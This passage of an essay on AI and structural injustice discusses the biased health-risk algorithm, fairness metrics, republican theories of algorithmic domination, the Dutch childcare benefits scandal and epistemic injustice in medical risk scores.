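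Rules that apply to all buyers would reduce the danger of losing work to a cheaper contractor. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, wants compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Radio Generation's *data annotation news* describes a separate Kenyan proposal for standards of care that would cover AI companies as well as their contractors. Kenya could enforce such standards only within its borders, but if Ghana and other countries that compete for the work adopted them too, a buyer would have less to gain by moving, just as Young's factory owner could pay more once his rivals had to.

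## From biased algorithms to unjust structures, 2019 to 2026

Most research on AI and injustice has concerned the people whom finished AI systems are used to assess, although making these systems can also harm the people who label the data. Computer scientists mostly tried to measure and remove bias inside the model. Philosophers who had read Young objected that a model can pass every test for bias and still help sustain an unjust arrangement. Many of them cite the algorithm that selected too few Black patients for extra care.

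### The health-risk algorithm

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to predict who will need them most. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide deck on the research, estimates that one such product covered 70 million patients a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined that product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software based each patient's score on the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. For patients in the rest of the top 45 percent, their own doctors considered whether the programme would help.

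The researchers compared the scores with signs of illness, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of chronic conditions. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software predicted cost, not illness, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

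To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Himmelreich and Lim misread these figures as the share of Black patients who got help and the share who should have. Only 3 percent of all patients qualified automatically, so the programme was far too small to help such large shares of Black patients.

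The fix was to change the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. When the researchers trained their own model to predict cost, 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring patients were Black. When they trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead, 26.7 percent were. The software's maker repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted health as well as cost cut this excess to 7,758. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports this as an 84 percent reduction in bias.

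These results describe a product as it was more than a decade ago, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers warned against applying their findings to other settings. The maker's national figures suggest that the problem was not limited to one hospital, but they do not show how today's software performs.

### Equal by which measure?

A fairness metric compares a rate between groups, such as how often a model selects people or misjudges them. The best-known dispute over metrics concerns COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Defenders of the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending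 for both groups, a property called calibration. Kasirzadeh (2022) explains in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that the two sides were using different standards of fairness.

Software can rarely meet all such standards at once. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 white patients and 200 of 1,000 Black patients need extra care. In each group, the software finds 60 percent of the patients who need it, and half of the patients it picks need it. It therefore picks 120 white and 240 Black patients. It wrongly picks 60 of the 900 white patients who don't need extra care (6.7 percent) and 120 of the 800 Black patients who don't (15 percent). Making these two error rates equal would make the groups differ on at least one of the other two measures, unless the software stopped picking anyone wrongly.

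Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, conclude that choosing between fairness metrics takes ethical and social judgment as well as mathematics. They also discuss the philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that most of these metrics are not necessary for fairness, so a model that fails one may still be fair. Hedden thinks the unfairness may lie in background conditions or in how people use the predictions.

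One problem with the health-risk algorithm arises in the choice of outcome, before anyone chooses a metric. An auditor who took cost as the outcome would have found the software well calibrated and approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar point about the usual validity checks, which cost would have passed. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing illness, rather than cost, among patients with equal scores. A metric can therefore detect this kind of injustice if somebody first chooses the right outcome, and that choice depends on knowing how American health care treats Black patients.

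### What a better label leaves alone

If the programme had 1,000 automatic places, the simulated correction would give Black patients 465 of them instead of 177, and 288 white patients would lose theirs. This is fairer, because the new patients are sicker than the ones they replace. But there would still be only 1,000 places, and the gap in spending would remain.

The new label can also mislead, because a chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than she is, and people whom the hospital never treats get no score. Lin and Chen point out that American electronic health records cover mostly white patients with private insurance.

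Himmelreich and Lim add that small disadvantages accumulate. Missing a place in the programme may matter little to a patient who can press her doctor for other treatment, but a lack of preventive care leads to further disadvantages. They also distinguish what started a disadvantage from what maintains it today. For example, people often trace Black Americans' lower trust in medicine to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim doubt that the study explains the distrust directly, because too few Black Americans know about it. They think current stereotypes and expectations explain more of the distrust, and reformers can address them.

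### Where the injustice lies

Lin and Chen define AI bias as AI systems interacting with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse, rather than as a feature of the algorithm. This implies that the same software could be biased in the United States and unbiased in a country where spending closely follows need. The definition also covers decisions that no test of a finished model would examine. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. A developer could build an excellent model for cystic fibrosis that passes every fairness test, while nobody builds one for sickle cell anaemia.

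Their definition is less clear about systems that leave an existing injustice unchanged. If the hospital's doctors had always overlooked the same Black patients, the software would have made nothing worse, yet Lin and Chen also object to systems that merely reproduce injustice. In the actual case, Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors' decisions corrected a small part of the software's bias, but much less than a better label would have.

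Kasirzadeh makes the strongest claim about background conditions. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing prices. Mandy's landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans through an algorithm that satisfies a fairness metric, and Mandy gets the maximum amount. She will probably still end up deep in debt because rents remain too high for her. Kasirzadeh concludes that the algorithm's fairness matters little if the company keeps making housing unaffordable.

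That seems right about Mandy, who needed a cheaper home more than she needed a loan. It is much less convincing about the hospital, where changing the label could bring extra care to seriously ill people even if nothing else changed. How much a fair algorithm achieves depends on whether it distributes something people need. Kasirzadeh herself treats fair distribution and structural reform as complements.

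Himmelreich and Lim place the injustice both in society, where the spending gap arises, and in the makers' decision to use cost as a proxy for health. They leave open whether AI is part of what John Rawls called the basic structure, the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that it is. His view is plausible when one product helps allocate care among 70 million patients. If he is right, such software would have to meet demands of justice directly, much as a tax system does.

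In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) applies Young's five forms of oppression to data systems. One of his examples of marginalisation is Street Bump, an app that used residents' smartphones to detect potholes in Boston. Older and poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the app received fewer reports from their streets. But collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem. Sex workers and political dissidents, for instance, may have good reasons to stay out of a database, and officials should still consider their interests.

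Naudts also warns against calling every algorithmic disadvantage oppression, and reserves the term for social groups whose disadvantages reinforce one another. Black patients belong to such a group, so a wrong score adds to disadvantages they already face elsewhere. Software may also sort people into groups that mean nothing outside the database, such as patients with a certain pattern of insurance claims. Naudts calls these people digitally vulnerable. If the software treats them badly, they may suffer an injustice, but they probably won't face the same barrier when they look for work or a home.

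### Duties by role

Kasirzadeh builds on Young's social connection model, as do Lin and Chen, but they emphasise different people. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the company and its designers, because of their power and privilege. She adds that computer scientists are also citizens, with responsibilities beyond the fairness of their own algorithms. Lin and Chen include nearly everyone, even people who merely use AI services or let others decide how to build them. They decide who should do what using Young's four considerations and Zheng's social roles.

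Himmelreich and Lim deny that only states must act, since private companies and billionaires also shape AI. They compare this responsibility to that of someone who spills water on a friend's laptop by pure accident. He isn't to blame, but he should pay for the repair. On this view, the software's maker had to correct the label even if nobody there could have known about the problem. The analogy fits the label better than the spending gap, because no one person caused the gap.

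In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, Jude Browne asks who has political responsibility for the structural effects of technologies such as AI. She had earlier distinguished traceable from untraceable harms, and the hospital case includes both. After the 2019 study traced the wrong scores to the label, a hospital that kept using the old version could be at fault in the ordinary sense. The spending gap still has too many causes to trace to anyone.

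*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg 2026) combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone able to take part in public argument shares responsibility for finding problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. For Buddeberg, this includes questioning the rules by which we judge AI, not just checking whether companies obey them. In the hospital case, people would discuss why only 3 percent of patients qualify automatically, as well as who those patients are. She thinks the chance of success against such powerful companies is poor, but holds that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on that chance.

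The table sets out the main duties these authors propose and applies them to the hospital.

| Role | Duty | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Examine the label, data and metrics, involve marginalised groups, and consider not building the system (Lin and Chen) | Test whether cost matches illness in each group before selling the software |
| Buyers | Check that the system suits the people they will use it on, and monitor its effects (Lin and Chen) | Compare the health of Black and white patients with equal scores every year |
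| Professional users | Review the system's advice critically, with enough knowledge and time to do so (Buddeberg) | Refer sick patients who got low scores, and report any pattern |
| Ordinary users and citizens | Join others in pressing for change (Lin and Chen; Naudts) | Support patients' groups that question how the hospital allocates places |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Require public documentation and let people contest decisions (Naudts) | Make companies disclose the label, and hospitals explain refusals |

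Some of these duties depend on others. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient and no information about the label can't review a score properly. Buddeberg doubts that organisations can often provide a human reviewer with the necessary competence. If the hospital asks its doctors to catch the software's mistakes without giving them time or training, the main effect is that it can blame them for the mistakes they miss.

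### Enforcing a number, enforcing a duty

A regulator can order a hospital to report how ill its Black and white patients are at each score and punish it if the gap is too large, but it would be much harder to punish a hospital for failing to pursue a more just social structure. Lin and Chen expect the objection that their view is vague and answer with recommendations for each stage of development. Some are easy to check, such as monitoring a model after deployment. Others, such as involving diverse groups in choosing a metric, have no obvious standard for compliance, and Naudts warns that companies may stage consultations and then ignore them.

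Events since 2019 partly support the defenders of metrics. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health research agency to review the use of race in medical algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One of these algorithms, a standard estimate of kidney function, contained an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients, which could delay a transplant. In 2023 the network that runs the American transplant waiting list required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old estimate had delayed. The network could enforce this because both the formula and the number that caused the error were known.

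But a precise rule can also miss the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that prohibited discrimination through decision tools. It also required health providers to look for tools that used race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The health-risk software did not use race, so a hospital could have done the required search without finding it.

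Auditors have also learned from the case. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is a suitable stand-in for patients' health outcomes or needs. A regulator could require a written answer, which would make answering the question an enforceable structural duty. Metrics are less settled than their defenders suggest. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether deployed models will worsen health disparities.

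European law may offer less help than Buddeberg assumes. She lists a directive on AI liability among the laws adopted, but the European Commission only proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act passed, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What a developer can change

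Another reply is that a software company can't reform American health care. It doesn't decide who has insurance or where hospitals are located, so blaming its model for the spending gap seems unfair. Young's followers can accept most of this, because they assign responsibility according to power. The maker of the health-risk software could do little about the gap, but it had full control over the label its model was trained to predict, and the choice of label affected a very large number of patients.

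Developers can sometimes influence medicine itself. Lin and Chen describe a study by Emma Pierson and colleagues of pain from osteoarthritis of the knee. Black, poorer and less educated patients report more pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that the readings miss. Developers would usually train a model to predict the doctors' readings. Pierson's team instead trained theirs to predict patients' own reports of pain, using X-rays from a diverse group. This model explained much more of the difference in pain, so the X-rays contained signs of damage that the standard guidelines had missed, which researchers had developed decades earlier, mostly from white British patients.

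This gives poorer patients evidence that their pain has a physical cause and gives doctors a reason to revise the guidelines, but it doesn't improve those patients' access to treatment. The study also suggests that developers should sometimes distrust the experts whose judgments they usually copy. Developers may be unable to do so if their customers want a product that agrees with existing practice.

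### The burden on users

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make the most direct political objection to the claim that ordinary users share responsibility. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, they argue that moral criticism of individual AI use distracts attention from companies and governments. Their examples include the backlash against Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, calls to save energy by being less polite to chatbots, and the small notice telling ChatGPT's users to check important information. Such warnings leave users to guard against problems that companies built into their products. Chatbots also suggest follow-up questions, which encourage the use that critics then condemn.

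Maitra and colleagues hold some people responsible for using AI badly. They think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information generated by AI, since checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. By the same reasoning, a doctor who follows a score without looking at the patient would be at fault. But they claim that blaming users tends to crowd out demands for regulation, because public debate can cover only so much. The evidence they cite comes from research on climate change, so it gives some reason to expect the same effect with AI but doesn't establish it.

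This objection is stronger against some of the things structural theorists ask of users than against others. Lin and Chen want people to act together to influence what companies build, which is close to the political action that Maitra and colleagues want. But a reader who learns that nearly everyone is responsible for AI bias may well conclude that she should delete her chatbot, and then feel that she has done her part. The patients in the hospital case didn't even have that option. They did not choose the risk software, most had probably never heard of it, and refusing to let the hospital score them might have kept them out of the programme.

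## Republican freedom and rule by algorithm, 1996 to 2026

Young's definition of structural injustice covers domination as well as deprivation. The hospital's risk software deprived some Black patients of extra care, but patients would have had no control over it even if every score had been right. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that people are unfree when they live under power they cannot control, even if others use it well.

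### The kindly master

In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Philip Pettit argued that a slave is unfree even if his master never gives him an order. Isaiah Berlin described "negative" freedom as being able to act without obstruction by others, and by that standard the slave is free for as long as his master leaves him alone. In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices that the other could make. A master who is too kind or too lazy to give orders still has that capacity.

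The capacity to interfere has to be ready for use, so a man who could buy a gun next week doesn't dominate anybody with it today. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts as interference removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. "At will and with impunity" means that nothing effectively controls how the powerful agent behaves. A judge can send people to prison, but she doesn't dominate them if the law and the appeal courts control her decisions. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they pass what he calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

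Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view, reply that it can explain the slave's unfreedom. The slave may be able to go to the market, but he can't insult his master and then go, because the master would stop him. This explanation works for most masters but fails for one so indulgent that he would put up with anything, and Pettit thinks even this man's slave is unfree. Jeremy Waldron objects that only the prospect of interference matters, not the bare possibility. Pettit answers that domination takes away a person's standing as well as her options, because her objections count only if the other party chooses to listen.

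### Looking for the dominator

For Pettit, a dominator must be an agent, either a person or an organised group, that is aware of its power. A housing market is neither, so on his account it can't dominate Sandy, only make it easier for landlords to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the "facilitation view" and contrasts it with theories on which structures themselves dominate.

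The dispute affects what we can say about automated decisions. Suppose Leila's childcare benefit stops after software flags her file, and an appeal takes a year. Tom sells furniture through an online marketplace, which can move him from the first page of search results to the tenth by changing its ranking system. On Pettit's account, the benefits agency dominates Leila if nobody effectively controls its power to stop her money, and the company that owns the marketplace may dominate Tom in the same way, even though no manager has heard of him. The software dominates neither of them. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper about domination at work, points out that Pettit counts the distant owners of a large corporation as dominators even if they know their workers only as numbers on a page.

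In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that Pettit focuses too much on the two parties and too little on what surrounds them. A mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your valuables. Pettit regards this as domination, but it is hard to say whom the mugger dominates. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone he has noticed and could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't seen him. If he dominates only the people he points the gun at, domination is no longer different from interference.

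Gädeke argues that an ordinary mugger doesn't dominate anyone, because his power is opportunistic and disappears when a police officer turns up. The power of a husband whose wife has no legal recourse against him is robust, because it survives changes in who is present and who is stronger. It depends on many other people, whom Gädeke, following Thomas Wartenberg, calls peripheral agents. They uphold the norms that make him powerful but don't dominate his wife themselves. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, the same mugger would dominate the women he notices but not the men. The women he hasn't noticed would suffer what Gädeke calls *systemic* domination, because they live under norms that lower their standing and that they have no authority to change.

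If a clerk stops Leila's payment out of spite and a supervisor restores it the next day, the clerk resembles the ordinary mugger. If the rules allow any clerk to stop it and the courts support them, the agency's power over her is robust. And if officials generally treat a foreign name as a sign of fraud, a parent with such a name suffers systemic domination even before she claims anything. Tom is harder to place because the company's position is durable, but furniture sellers don't obviously have a lower social standing than other people. Gädeke does allow for small, local hierarchies, such as a school where the staff let a bully torment children who like *Star Wars*, so a marketplace might qualify.

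In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis keeps the dominator but adds a third party. In his example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to get her out. If he would treat a trapped man the same way, and men are as likely as women to fall in, his domination of her is merely interpersonal. It becomes structural if somebody is pushing women, and only women, into pits. Whoever does the pushing is what Vrousalis calls a *regulator*, meaning an agent, role or internalised norm that upholds the relationship between the other two. He thinks that people who say structures dominate confuse what makes domination possible with who does it.

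A regulator must do more than contribute causally. In Vrousalis's example, someone who trips over a wire and accidentally kills the leader of a feminist revolution helps patriarchy to survive, but the stumble doesn't express patriarchy. In Leila's case, the legislators who wrote the benefit rules and the judges who enforce them are probably regulators. In Tom's case, the contract law that lets the company rewrite its terms is probably one too. Shoppers who click on the first result also add to the company's power, but they are hardly expressing a view about where sellers belong.

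Alex Gourevitch counts far more people as dominators. He argues that a Roman slave had many masters, because ordinary citizens defended the law of slavery and helped catch runaways, and that all owners of productive property dominate workers in a similar way. *Up Close and Personal* answers that these people are causes of domination by particular masters and employers. That is already a good reason to oppose what they do, and calling them all dominators makes the list too long to be useful.

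The same paper considers the opposite complaint, that competition constrains employers so much that they dominate no one, and that workers are instead subject to the impersonal power of the market. Tom's marketplace could say that it must use whichever ranking sells most or lose to its rivals. Someone forced at gunpoint to act as a jailer doesn't dominate the prisoner, because he has no choice, but a company that could make a profit with several different rankings does have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm cuts. It is likewise doubtful that they face domination without a dominator, because somebody installed the algorithm and can switch it off.

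Vrousalis's version is the most helpful for assigning duties, because it distinguishes the party that holds the power from those who could take it away. Gädeke's version better explains why Leila might be afraid to apply.

### Would machines be better masters?

If domination requires a will, replacing officials with software might reduce it. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that republicans should welcome this. The rule of law is supposed to protect people from the whims of the powerful, but the officials who apply the law still use their own judgment. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", for example, decides whom to suspect. Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest the officer's decisions and have equal influence over the law, among other conditions. Sparks and Jayaram think that even when these conditions are met, the person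 being searched depends on the officer's will.

An automated system has no will, so by Pettit's definition it can't dominate. It applies the same criteria to everyone instead of deciding each case afresh, so nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood. Sparks and Jayaram add that the people's representatives must control the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it should rely only on reasons everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that meets none of these conditions passes on the will of the bankers.

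The main difficulty is that automation can shift discretion rather than remove it. Somebody chooses the data, the outcome to predict and the score at which a file gets extra attention, and each choice affects every claimant at once. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a ruler's general rules are better than his whims, because people at least know where they stand, but that is true only if people know the rules. Leila can't plan around a model whose criteria are secret or change each time the agency retrains it. A consistently applied rule can also be unlawful, as it was in Robodebt, Australia's automated system for raising welfare debts.

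Sparks and Jayaram accept that if domination is about unequal standing, as Gädeke holds, a system could dominate without involving anyone's will. But they argue that automation would still promote social equality, because software never acts in bad faith and can't be anyone's social superior. This conclusion seems hasty, since a model that treats non-citizens as likely cheats lowers their standing even if its designers meant well. Only the requirement of acceptable reasons would rule out such a model.

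They also admit some unease about being sentenced by a machine, even if the sentence is just. A defendant can blame a judge and expect her to feel it, but it makes no sense to resent software. Its designer can often say he didn't foresee this particular case. They suggest that a democratic community may need officials whom citizens can judge in return.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, looks at systems that already fail the conditions Sparks and Jayaram set, and regards his argument as complementary to theirs. His examples are mostly advertisements and social media feeds. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he adjusts his behaviour to a power he doesn't control. At the political level, Facebook executives had to decide whether to block the Myanmar military's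 incitement against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the victims had no authority over the decision. Leaving a platform doesn't help much, because the platform still influences other people's votes.

The ring is a weak example because the man avoids the problem with one click, and an advertisement doesn't remove, penalise or misrepresent any of his options. Hamilton concedes that newspapers and television have a similar power over their audiences, and that recent research has eased some fears about feeds radicalising people. He replies that the capacity to influence users is enough for domination. But if every editor who could influence readers dominates them, domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about, which philosophers call the problem of "cheap domination". The charge is much stronger in a case like Tom's, because he may lose his living if one company moves him down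 its list, whereas a reader can buy another newspaper.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their claims afterwards. In 2013 the public learned that criminals had been bringing people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits and leave, and politicians demanded tougher checks. That year the tax office began using a risk model trained on past applications to predict which ones were likely to be wrong. It scored each application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials had no information about why a score was high. Until October 2018 the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

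Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies at once. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, before establishing whether any particular parent had done anything wrong. It therefore isn't clear how many of the scandal's victims the risk model had picked out.

The demands for repayment caused much of the harm. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and prove that they had. Suppose childcare cost €14,000 in a year, the benefit covered €12,000, and a mother could prove she had paid all but €500 of the rest. A proportionate demand would have been about €430, but the tax office would reclaim the full €12,000. It refused the usual instalment plan to parents it judged, often on poor evidence, to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The highest administrative court for these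 cases upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Some parents who asked to see their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost completely.

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published that December, criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. In 2022 his government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax office. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

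The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, cancelled many debts and offered more to people with larger losses. Nearly 70,000 people applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the recovery office recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Their children can receive between €2,000 and €10,000. Redress has been slow and, under a 2025 plan, will not be complete until 2027.

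Courts had also placed more than 2,000 of the victims' children in care since 2015. Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that affected families were no more likely to face child protection measures than similar families, so the scandal may not have caused most of these removals.

### Who dominated the parents?

On Pettit's account, the tax office dominated parents because it could take away money that their families depended on, it knew that it could, and for years nobody effectively stopped it. This includes parents it never investigated, who kept their benefits only because officials had not picked them. The office can't claim it didn't know how it was using this power, because in 2017 one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Palmen became the minister in charge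 of redress in December 2024.

Vrousalis's regulators here were the legislators, who wrote a strict law, and the judges, who read it more strictly than they had to. Neither group could stop a particular mother's payment, but the tax office could not have kept demanding the full amount without them. Gädeke's account explains why some parents were in greater danger. A Dutch-born mother who couldn't find a receipt faced the same robust power as everyone else, but officials were less likely to suspect her.

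The scandal doesn't refute Sparks and Jayaram, because officials still made the decisions, and citizenship was not a reason everyone could accept. Full automation might have spared parents some arbitrary refusals of instalment plans, but it would also have applied the all-or-nothing rule to every one of them. Sparks and Jayaram's condition of public control raises a harder problem, since an elected parliament had demanded the crackdown. Voters with no children in childcare had little reason to notice what happened next. Pettit foresaw this sort of danger, which is why he wants individuals and minorities to be able to contest public decisions as well as vote.

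### Contesting a decision under European law

Pettit proposed in 1996 to reduce domination by protecting the weak, regulating the strong and giving the weak new resources. Dutch parents had a right of appeal throughout, but it did little to help them when they couldn't see their files and the courts approved the rule they were challenging. To contest a decision effectively, Leila needs to know the reasons for it and have someone independent reconsider it. She may also need a lawyer, and enough money to live on until the appeal is over.

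EU law gives her some of this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to a significant decision that a computer makes alone can usually demand human review and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are also entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data produced the outcome, and that a formula alone is not enough. But Dutch officials examined the flagged files themselves, so the tax office could have argued that no computer had made the decisions alone. Adding a human reviewer can therefore reduce a claimant's rights even if the reviewer offers her no real protection.

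The AI Act fits the Dutch case better. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system, and people can ask what part it played in a decision that seriously affects them. A model that only selects files for checking might count as doing preparatory work, which the Act sometimes exempts, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, as the Dutch model did. However, the main requirements won't apply until December 2027, and none of them would have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which came from the benefits law and how judges read it.

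Tom has to rely mainly on the Digital Services Act, which Hamilton credits with limiting the power of technology companies. Online platforms must disclose the main criteria they use to rank and recommend items, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't use profiling. If the marketplace demotes Tom's listing for breaking its rules, it must give him reasons and, unless it is a small company, let him complain through a process that isn't fully automated. If it changes the ranking for everybody and he ends up on page ten, he loses just as many customers but has no comparable right to individual reasons.

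Hamilton wants people to have more control over the algorithms they use, and wants institutions above the state that can hold international companies to account. The European Commission is partly such an institution, since it supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. That gives the public some control over the marketplace, but Tom can't make the Commission take up his case. He would probably have more influence if he and the other sellers organised and bargained with the company over ranking changes before it made them.

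## Epistemic injustice, from Fricker in 2007 to generative AI

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone whom nobody believes. Dutch parents could appeal against the tax office, but many faced officials who already regarded them as cheats. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that people in this position suffer a distinct wrong in their capacity as knowers. This can happen because listeners give their word too little weight, or because nobody has the concepts to make sense of their experience.

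### Fricker's cases

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who they are. Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, stands trial for raping a white woman. The evidence suggests a left-handed man beat her, and Robinson can't use his left arm, but the white jurors convict him because they won't take his word over hers. Fricker's other example is Marge Sherwood in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, who rightly suspects Ripley of murdering her fiancé. The fiancé's father is fond of her but dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker treats mistaken doubt as an innocent error, not an injustice, when the listener had good grounds for distrust.

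Hermeneutical injustice means being unable to understand or communicate one's experience because one's group had too little part in making the shared concepts. In the early 1970s, Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a senior physicist repeatedly groped her. She became ill from the stress, resigned and applied for unemployment benefits. When officials asked why she had left, she could only give "personal reasons", and they refused her claim. Neither she nor the professor had the concept of sexual harassment, but only she was harmed by lacking it. In 1975 she and other women at Cornell met, found that they all had similar stories and chose the name "sexual harassment" for what they had experienced.

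### From prejudiced listeners to institutions

Fricker hoped that listeners would learn to notice their prejudices and correct for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replied in 2012 that this would not be enough, partly because people can lose credibility without anyone being prejudiced. Listeners often take standard grammar as a sign of education. If a society gives one group bad schools, listeners will tend to believe that group's members less, even if they have nothing against them. Anderson therefore proposed institutional remedies, including equal schooling and workplaces where different groups mix. As in Young's example, the injustice results from many people each following a fairly sensible rule.

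Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin extended the worry to moral argument in 2013. Discourse ethics, the tradition of Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, tests norms by whether everyone affected could agree to them in open discussion. Jaggar and Tobin argued that using this method in an unequal society tends to favour the claims of those with more power. Their criticism poses a problem for Buddeberg, who relies on Apel to explain how people should discuss AI.

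Most of the AI cases belong to this structural branch. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, follows the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer in distinguishing wrongs between one speaker and one listener from wrongs in the institutions through which people pool what they know. A hospital's software is part of such an institution.

### A score against a patient's word

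In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* on Kathryn, an American patient with endometriosis. A hospital was treating her severe pain with opioids until staff abruptly stopped and sent her home. She eventually traced this to NarxCare, software that uses prescription records to score a patient's risk of misusing drugs. The records listed her sick dogs' medicines under her name.

The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argued in 2023 that such scores lead doctors to trust the software over the patient. She also thinks they take over the concept of addiction. As Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) explain in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, the algorithm helps to settle what "addiction" means in a diagnosis without any human taking part. A patient who disagrees has nobody to argue with, because her doctor can't say how the software reached its score. Kay and colleagues mention a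 similar case in which a prisoner lost his chance of parole because of a COMPAS score and stayed in prison even after he showed human supervisors evidence for his case.

Kathryn's case fits Fricker's definition only in part, because the score was wrong due to the dogs' prescriptions, not prejudice about who Kathryn was. Anderson's version fits better, since the hospital's procedure gave a patient's explanation too little weight. To test Pozzi's claim, researchers could show doctors the same patient's account with a high score, a low score or no score, and measure how much the score changes their belief in the account. If a high score lowered women's credibility more than men's, Fricker's narrower definition would also apply.

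### Treated alike without knowing it

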